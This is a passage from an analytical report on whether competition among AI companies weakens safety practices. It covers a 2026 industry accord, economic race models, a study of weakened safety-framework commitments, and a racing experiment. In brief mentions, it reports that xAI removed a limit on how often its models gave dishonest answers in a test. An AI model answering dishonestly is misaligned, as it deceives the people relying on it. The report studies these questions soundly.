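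On September 29, President Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies committed to four layers of checks, including internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and does not slow any of them down. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as morally binding, with legislation possible later. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

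Signatories therefore have a moral duty to check their own safety work and let others check it. They have no duty to delay a model, even if the audits go badly, and they face no penalty for ignoring the accord. All six are American, so the accord doesn't apply to the Chinese open-weight developers. The accord could still help if outside auditors find problems that a company would have missed or kept quiet. This would address some of the complaints about rushed testing, but it wouldn't remove the companies' reason for rushing.

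*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why audits may not be enough. In the model, each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which makes later AI systems less dangerous. But a company that slows down risks losing the commercial prize for arriving first, and it ignores the benefit of the extra safety to its rivals. With three equal companies, each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

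The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its results for three companies are striking:

| Situation | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Every company spends a quarter of its computing power on safety | Not given | 53.6 percent |
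| One rule sets the same slower pace for all | 69 months | 4.1 percent |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and then adjusted the strength of competition until the companies in the model raced at the assumed speed. These numbers are therefore not forecasts. The model assumes that competition makes companies race, so it can't show that this happens in reality. It is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, a rule about safety spending helps, but neither it nor the accord reduces what each company gains from going faster.

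Gan also finds that if one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. This is somewhat more hopeful than Karnofsky's view that some of Anthropic's competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. But the result depends on how Gan's model divides the prize, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every company.

In Gan's model, adding more companies makes each of them race harder. However, if every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. That result seems to contradict the worry about follower uplift, but real publications are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign competitors. A paper that helps one follower partly catch up is probably more like adding a competitor than ending the race.

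### Proposals for shared limits

On November 30, two months after the accord, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

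They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten each time has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which also falls as predictions improve.

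The proposal doesn't bind anyone, including OpenAI. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should make this commitment. But without a defined limit, nobody could show that a company had broken the commitment. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh for a first proposal, but it accurately describes what OpenAI has agreed to so far.

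OpenAI put itself at some disadvantage by publishing its own perplexity figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage and quoted a researcher who pointed out that Anthropic had shared less.

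Anthropic published its own figures on December 4, less than two weeks after OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures and that companies must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. As with access for outside evaluators, one leading company's openness seems to have encouraged another's. Competition favored caution here, but a company gives up much less by publishing a chart than by delaying a model, and an offer to collaborate doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop at any particular point.

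Kaplan also explained that loss would make a poor limit by itself because companies measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, and the rule would encourage it to do so. Pachocki's proposal would need the other measurements it allows for alongside perplexity. The training that OpenAI paused in the summer was reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have required that pause.

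## Framework revisions across twelve companies and an experiment on racing

Most of the decisions described so far became public because someone complained or a company made an announcement, so they may not be typical. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is a more systematic study of one sign of caution, written commitments. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve companies' safety frameworks and counted how many commitments the revisions strengthened or weakened.

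### Tracing 710 commitments

Only seven of the twelve companies had issued more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. The results don't cover the other five (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia). Zhu traced 12 of the 19 revisions. Of the seven revisions left out, five were Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a copy of the policy that marks every edit, so Anthropic's figures come only from its two major rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0.

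Zhu defined a commitment as any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether it had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. New commitments had their own category. A change counted only if it was material, meaning that it affected what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what happens after a bad result. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve months, which counts as weaker.

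Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, though only eight were relocations. The older versions contained 536 commitments, so about 43 percent became weaker or left the framework, 14 percent became stronger, and the rest stayed the same.

Adding up Zhu's results for each revision gives these totals by company:

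| Company | Revisions traced | Existing commitments changed | Share of these weakened, removed or relocated | New commitments | Share of all changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 94 percent | 10 | 57 percent |
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 88 percent | 48 | 62 percent |
| Naver | 1 | 15 | 73 percent | 9 | 71 percent |
| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 69 percent | 8 | 86 percent |
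| xAI | 4 | 66 | 65 percent | 22 | No explanation published |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 59 percent | 19 | 63 percent |
| Meta | 1 | 24 | 46 percent | 57 | 67 percent |

Companies often weakened a commitment by deleting a number. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was a substantial acceleration in AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the factor of two and the dates, and now compares progress with "historical rates". In June 2026 xAI removed a limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a particular test, and replaced it with a general statement that it applies criteria for acceptable risk. Without a number, outsiders have a much harder time showing that a company has exceeded its own limit.

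A few of the changes concern competitors directly. OpenAI's rule on rivals that lack safeguards is one of the weakenings in the count. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, also lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model. Zhu found no such provision in version 2.0, although that version already made the value of DeepMind's safeguards depend on whether other companies adopted them.

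### What the 75 percent leaves out

The figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a framework would fall from 75 percent to about 48 percent. Meta's share would fall from 46 percent to about 14 percent, because Meta mostly added new material in its 2026 revision. But this way of counting is too generous, since a new promise to write a report doesn't make up for losing a promise not to release a dangerous model. Overall, companies loosened many of their old promises while adding a large number of new ones, and counting them doesn't show whether the new ones are worth as much.

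Zhu also counts as weakened the 54 changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving them out lowers the weakened share to 70 percent, and treating them all as strengthened would lower it to about 58 percent. One of them is Meta's rule for models that reach its "high" risk threshold, which changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than these phrases suggest. Under the old rule, Meta already had to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and under the new one it needs strong evidence that its safeguards have done so before it releases the model.

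Each change also has the same weight, so Microsoft's less frequent discussions count as much as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. And a framework that has lost many commitments can still be stricter than one that never had them. In the snapshot by Stelling and colleagues, published before Anthropic's latest rewrite, Anthropic had the highest overall score of the twelve companies, at only 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

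### Which changes the companies announced

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64 percent of material changes, including additions, the reader would not. For 34 percent of material changes, the company mentioned the commitment, or the kind of commitment, without making clear how it had changed. For the other 30 percent, it didn't mention the change at all. These figures exclude xAI, which published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

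Companies failed to announce 70 percent of weakenings clearly, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. If a vague mention counts as an announcement, those figures fall to 33 and 30 percent. So companies mentioned weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear. Google DeepMind, for instance, said it had "sharpened" its definitions in the revision that removed the factor of two. OpenAI listed twelve changes with its 2025 framework but didn't mention that continuing to give outside researchers and governments access to its models had become optional.

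This doesn't show that anyone meant to hide bad news. Employees who write a changelog may concentrate on the parts they worked on and are proud of. But outsiders who rely on such announcements to judge whether a company is becoming less careful will miss a lot.

The new laws don't fix this, because a company can satisfy them with a general description of what changed. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change to its framework, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Companies did not clearly announce 60 percent of changes in the revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in those completed afterward, though there were only three revisions in the first group and five in the second. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A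 redline helps, but it doesn't always make the direction clear. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions as a check and found that the company had marked all five material changes but never stated the direction of two.

### How reliable the counts are

Claude Fable 5.1, an AI model, compared the versions and proposed a code for each of the 710 commitments, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and checked 45 of the rest, which led to one correction. The model then repeated the task three times without seeing the earlier codes, and Zhu re-examined all 249 commitments where any of the new codes differed from the existing one.

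As a further test, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers normally require on this measure even for tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore more reliable than the 64 percent figure. The two models classified 77 and 78 percent of the sampled changes as weakenings, compared with Zhu's 85 percent.

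Zhu was the only human to code any of the commitments, and had also written the rules and had a hypothesis to test. All the models came from Anthropic, whose policy supplied more of the changes than any other company's. The models showed no sign of favoring Anthropic, since it has one of the highest shares of weakened commitments and the overall share is still 67 percent without it.

The main limitation here is that Zhu didn't test whether competition caused the changes. The data don't measure how close a company's competitors were when it revised its framework. Companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience and might have removed impractical promises even without competition. Microsoft and Naver, which aren't usually counted among the frontier leaders, also weakened most of the commitments they changed. The share of changes that weakened a commitment didn't rise over time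 (it was 78 percent before 2026 and 72 percent since), but different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods.

### Two indices over time

Frameworks are only part of what companies disclose. Since 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers on 100 indicators of how open they are, including about their data, computing power and risks. The average score was 37 in the first edition, according to Fortune. Wan, Klyman and colleagues found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that it rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025.

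The fall is weak evidence that the same companies became more secretive, because the researchers changed their method in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that they added indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The four newcomers alone probably don't account for the fall. If the other nine companies had kept the 2024 average of 58, the newcomers would have had to score about zero to bring the average down to 40. But the harder indicators could account for much of it.

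Wan, Klyman and colleagues also found that the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, a company may disclose about as much as its peers, whether those peers are becoming more or less open.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies, is slightly more favorable. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top grade, a C+, according to a Los Angeles Times article on Magzter. In the newest edition, from July 2026, Anthropic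 kept its C+ while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade.

These grades are also hard to compare across editions. The index has grown from six companies to nine, and from 33 indicators in an earlier edition to 37. Reviewers decide for themselves how to weight each indicator, so a change of half a grade may mean very little.

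The reviewers' comments in July are more relevant than the grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, "some citing competitor-contingent conditions". The reviewers still gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, so they evidently thought a company could weaken an important promise and still be ahead of its peers. They considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's pauses that summer.

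### What race models predict

Neither these indices nor Zhu's counts can separate the effect of competition from that of other changes between 2023 and 2026. Economists and game theorists can do so in a formal model, but they must assume how companies behave.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest reason to expect a shrinking lead to reduce safety. In its model, each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

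Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen a safety level of *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also the value it could then expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the second team then halves the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent.

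In this model, once the lead is smaller than *e*, the leader gives up 1/*e* units of safety for every unit of lead it loses, so pass-through is at least 100 percent. When the lead is larger than *e*, pass-through is zero. But if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety, and a smaller lead makes no difference.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In the older model, companies choose a level of safety once and compete to finish first. In this one, two companies earn profits throughout and can adjust their speed at any time in response to each other. A disaster still hurts everyone, here by ending both companies' profits. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk begins when the more capable company gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high,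 racing forever is not an equilibrium, because at least one company would do better by changing its strategy. Instead, the leader can slow down or stop while the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research allows. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

In this equilibrium the leader doesn't rush as its rival approaches, because once they are level, the rival has just as much to lose from a disaster. The follower has a reason to hurry, since the leader is less willing to wait for a company that stays far behind. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader may keep racing. Cooperation is also harder when companies can hide their newest models, because one of them could build a lead before the other noticed. So information about rivals helps companies cooperate in this model, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it usually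 makes the race more dangerous.

### An experiment with 338 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) describe how real people behaved in a simple race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, under these rules:

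- Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half.
- If both players choose Safe, each earns 1 unit of money in that round. If both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last.
- The player who has taken the most steps wins 100 units, worth £2. In a tie, they share the prize.
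- The winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who tie face the same risk, but a player who loses the race does not.

If the maximum risk is 60 percent, for example, a player who wins after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

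The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

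The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their original hypotheses failed. Such analyses are useful for generating ideas, but they are more likely than planned ones to produce patterns due to chance.

People tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, which was the strongest pattern in the experiment. In the main regressions, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8 to 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent probability to 65 to 70 percent. But in the preregistered type of regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs of players, the factor was only about 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore be due to some pairs playing more aggressively than others throughout.

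The evidence on being ahead or behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed regression, the effect of a bigger lead depended on what had happened in the previous round:

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | 26 percent lower |
| Only the opponent chose Unsafe | 8 percent lower |
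| Only the player chose Unsafe | 19 percent higher |
| Both players chose Unsafe | 23 percent higher |

These figures follow from the published coefficients, but the researchers report a significance test only for the first. It was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the regression left out each player's first choice of the race. In simpler regressions that estimated one effect for all situations, a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play, but the effect was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. Players get ahead by making Unsafe choices, so those in front are often the ones who were inclined to take risks from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions show associations and not the effect of one choice on the next.

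The experiment is mainly relevant to the prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that a leader becomes less safe as its lead shrinks. It supports that prediction only for players who were ahead when both had just chosen Safe, and only in some versions of the analysis. It can't test the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh predict, because a setback in the experiment hurts only the winner, so neither player has reason to worry about a disaster caused by the other.

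The experiment is also a poor model of a large AI company because players had no customers, regulators or reputation to consider, and the prize was £2. Each player faced one opponent with the same abilities, so the researchers never varied how strong the competition was. A more direct test of follower uplift would give randomly chosen trailing players a few free steps, then check whether their opponents started choosing Unsafe more often than leaders whose rivals got no help.

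## Whether rivals' progress explains the changes

The evidence comes from about a dozen documented cases, because researchers cannot give a randomly chosen AI company a few months of progress and observe how its rivals respond. These cases differ in many ways besides the strength of the competition.

| Case | Position at the time | Main rivals | What changed | Did the company cite rivals? | Later reversed? |
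|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first chatbot, 2022 | Had an unreleased chatbot | OpenAI and Google | Anthropic held it back until after ChatGPT | Yes, years later | The release ended the delay |
| Google's Bard, early 2023 | Ahead in research, behind in products | OpenAI and Microsoft | Google accepted more risk and launched a chatbot that made things up | No; an executive denied rushing | Not clearly |
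| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Leader | Google | OpenAI ran its main tests for catastrophic risks in a week | No | It promised more time, but testers complained again in 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Near the top, then in front | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google published its first safety report three weeks after launch | For faster launches, not for the late report | It added details later |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Near the top | Google and DeepSeek | A new rule permits weaker safeguards if a rival lacks them | Yes | No, but OpenAI has announced no use of it |
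| o3, April 2025 | Near the top | Google and DeepSeek | Some testers had only days | For faster releases, not for shorter tests | Partly, with more outside access in 2026 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Newer challenger | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | xAI published no system card at launch | No | Partly, with cards for later models |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Recently overtaken | Google | OpenAI released it quickly, with no known cut in safety testing | Internally; executives denied it in public | Does not apply |
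| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Near the top | OpenAI and Google | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ahead in hacking ability | OpenAI and Google | Anthropic kept it from the public | No | After two months, with a similar model |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | Follower | Anthropic and OpenAI | Meta published a full safety report on launch day | None reported | No |
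| OpenAI's pauses, July to September 2026 | Close to Anthropic | Anthropic and Google | OpenAI stopped some training and added monitoring | Only as a cost of pausing | It resumed training and kept the monitoring |

Companies cited competition as a reason for becoming less careful only when they rewrote their policies, never to explain short tests or a late report. Competition may still have played a part in those cases. A company can argue in public that a rule does little good if it binds only one developer, but it would find it much harder to admit that it tested a model for less time because Google was about to launch one.

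The last column provides limited evidence. If a rival's progress led a company to loosen its standards, the company might tighten them again once the rival fell back. The top American companies have mostly been too closely matched for anyone to see whether this happens.

### Leaders being caught and companies behind

Several of these companies were trailing rather than defending a lead. Google had no product to match ChatGPT in early 2023, xAI was trying to establish itself in 2025, and Meta was behind in 2026. Google's Bard and xAI's Grok 4 are among the least careful launches in the table, while Meta's was one of the better documented, so being behind doesn't by itself determine how careful a company is. Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard to classify because it launched without a safety report but also, by many accounts, put Google in the lead.

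The remaining cases, apart from Anthropic's first chatbot, involve OpenAI and Anthropic at or near the top, and the evidence from them is mixed. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI shortened some of its testing and wrote its rule on rivals, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. But from April 2026 both companies held models back or stopped training, although they still had close rivals. This shouldn't have happened if a smaller gap simply meant less caution. Competition may instead weaken precautions against dangers that still look hypothetical, and have less influence once a model can break into real systems. That explanation fits the cases better, but it rests on only a few of them and was easy to think of afterward.

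The effect of helping followers catch up also depends on whether leaders or followers take more risks. If companies gamble mainly because they are behind, catching up could make a follower more careful, even if it puts pressure on the leader. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han somewhat supports this idea, though its evidence on players who were behind was statistically weak.

### Other explanations

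Even a company with no rivals would want to launch early, since delay postpones revenue. Google's conference may have determined the launch date of GPT-4o, or OpenAI may have wanted to sell a product that was ready. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4, which some testers had for six months, doesn't show which explanation is right. Between the start of testing on GPT-4 and the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI gained both serious competitors and millions of customers, and either could have led it to shorten the tests.

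Gan faces a similar problem in his economic model of three racing companies. In its baseline, each company refuses to wait another month unless the delay lowers the accumulated hazard, a measure of danger over the whole period, by at least 0.083. Impatience and indifference to the other companies' losses account for less than a tenth of that figure. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for first place because the model contains no other possible cause. That inference is legitimate in a model with so few forces, but a real company has many other reasons to hurry, so we can't attribute to its rivals whatever the other known causes leave unexplained.

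Better automated testing, rather than rivals' progress, could plausibly explain the short tests of o3 and similar models, but it isn't a serious explanation for the other changes. Even for those models, it doesn't explain the complaints about missing fine-tuning tests.

The case for a cause other than rivals' progress is strongest for Anthropic's rewrite, because the company's old thresholds had proved unworkable. Its tests gave ambiguous results, and the highest levels of security looked impossible to reach in time. Microsoft and Naver also weakened most of the commitments they changed, even though they weren't competing for the lead. However, a company can much more easily accept a rule that might require it to pause for several years if no competitor will use that time to get ahead. Competition therefore helped make Anthropic's thresholds unworkable.

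*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal post about the rewrite, points out that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have invented this reason in 2026, although the exception in its first policy covered only an extreme emergency. Internal discussions of the new approach began in early 2025, around the time DeepSeek released R1, but no known account connects the two.

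xAI shows how little outsiders can learn when a company gives no reasons. In February 2025 it committed to having external red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that by August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It had also replaced several firm commitments with discretionary ones. xAI may have found the original promises impractical, or it may have wanted to move faster, and the text is the same either way.

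Weak regulation explains the timing of late safety reports better than competition does. The lapses of 2025 followed a change of government in the United States, and disclosure improved as legal deadlines approached. But competition can add to the effect of weak regulation, because a company rushing to compete will first cut the precautions that nobody requires.

The departure of cautious employees is a weaker explanation. After Timnit Gebru left in late 2020, Google still kept LaMDA private for two more years. Several of Google's reviewers reportedly quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns, but they left after it had begun rushing to catch up with ChatGPT. Their departures may still have made later lapses more likely.

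Finally, companies may use their rivals as an excuse for changes they wanted anyway. If so, we would expect them to talk about competition in public and much less in private. Google and OpenAI did the opposite: they declared code reds internally and later played down their rivals' influence on Bard and GPT-5.2. The excuse theory fits the written policies better, since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause while stating that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to publicly disclose any use of their new exceptions, and a company looking for an excuse would probably have avoided making that promise.

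Rivals' progress is the best explanation for the launch of Bard, and it probably played a large part in Anthropic's decision to drop its pause. It is one of several plausible causes of OpenAI's shorter tests. Competition made everyone busier, but it is hard to say whether it contributed to the late safety reports in any other way.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the missing evidence is inside the companies. A release that surprises the industry, as DeepSeek-R1 did, comes fairly close to an experiment, because the leaders' existing plans can't have taken it into account. If a leader's testing schedules from just before and just after such a release became public, researchers could look for the following patterns:

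| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| A shrinking gap | The leader shortens planned tests soon after the surprise, mainly for products that compete with the rival's |
| General commercial pressure | It shortens tests before launches that matter for revenue, whatever its rivals are doing |
| Better automated tests | It completes the same tests in less time and finds no more problems after release |
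| Unworkable thresholds | It changes a rule as its own models approach the threshold, and companies without close rivals do so too |
| Weak regulation | Companies in different competitive positions loosen together and tighten together before a legal deadline |
| Staff departures | Standards fall after particular people leave, with no change in the market |
| Rivals as an excuse | Managers mention rivals in public but not when they make the decision |

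Researchers could already attempt a cruder version with written commitments, using Zhu's published collection of 43 framework files to check whether companies weaken their frameworks more often in the months after a rival's model catches up. Dating the changes would be difficult because companies changed the text of nine files without giving them new version numbers. And with only 19 officially labeled revisions, the study could detect only a very large effect.

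Testing schedules would be more valuable. The outside evaluators who now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic could record how long each company plans to test a model and every later change, with the reason for it. Even a few years of records would cover a limited number of releases, so for now the best causal evidence comes from other fields.

### Races in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of how well each shape fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to test whether competition leads to faster and worse work.

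Hill and Stein used predicted citations as a measure of competition, since scientists know roughly which proteins are important before they start. They predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive from facts available in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams were more likely to race each other to solve the higher-ranked structures. Scientists finished these structures over two months sooner, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

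Important proteins might be harder to solve well. To test whether this explains the lower quality, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and care less about being first. Only 19 percent of these groups' structures led to a publication, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen as much for these groups as for other scientists as the proteins became more important. It did fall, but by less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate cut the time scientists took to finish the most important structures by more than four months, or about 20 percent, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

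They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Some imagined that another team was almost certainly working on a similar project, and the others imagined that this was very unlikely. On average, the first group planned to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. In a survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the planned time in every field studied.

Hill and Stein explain that competition should lower quality in another field only if losing the race is damaging and quality depends on the time spent on the work. Both conditions hold at least partly for frontier AI. But the scientists they studied feared rivals whose progress they couldn't see, whereas a leading AI company can try its followers' models. The study is therefore better evidence about the fear of competition in general than about a leader's reaction to one follower.

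Shorter testing may not be proportionally weaker. In the survey, the scientists who expected a competitor cut their planned time by about a third, but their score for planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, fell by only 3.4 percent. However, they may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip more checks.

Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. AI companies can also fix a flawed model after its release, but they can't undo an attack the model has already made possible.

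### Vehicle inspections and credit ratings

Chile's vehicle inspection market is closer to the situation of a leader facing a new rival. Private companies check cars for safety and emissions, and the government decides when another company may enter a local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) compares 13 markets where the government allowed more competitors with 49 where it didn't. It follows the same cars over time by license plate, so a change in the mix of cars couldn't explain the results.

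After a competitor opened, existing inspection stations were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass a car more than ten years old. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from about 90 to 95 percent, so the stations rejected half as many cars. The effect was smaller and less precise when the researchers didn't account for separate long-term trends at each station. The stations began passing more cars about two quarters before the competitor opened, when they already knew it was coming. An AI leader could likewise become less careful because it expects to lose its lead, well before any benchmark shows that it has lost it.

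Most of the increase came when a station lost its monopoly, and further competitors made little difference. In Santiago, which already has many stations, Barahona and colleagues found no clear effect of having more competitors nearby. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, a study of 28 million emissions tests, found that stations with more competitors were more lenient, but the effect of one more station nearby was less than 0.1 percentage points. Frontier AI already has at least three leading companies. If competition works the same way there, these companies may already have made most of the compromises it can force on them, and helping one more follower catch up would change little. In Gan's model, however, each additional company makes the others race harder.

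Drivers want their cars to pass, so a lenient station attracts customers directly. AI companies have a weaker form of this incentive, because their customers don't ask for untested models but do prefer early access and fewer refusals.

Studies of credit ratings show how uncertain such findings can be, even with much more data than exists on AI companies. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as the agency Fitch grew, ratings from its established rivals Moody's and S&P rose and predicted default less accurately. But Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2016) accounted for differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. A similar hidden cause could easily mislead anyone who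 tries to learn about competition from twelve AI cases.

### When the indirect effect is larger

Anyone deciding whether to publish a finding that helps followers has to compare its direct and indirect effects. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on.

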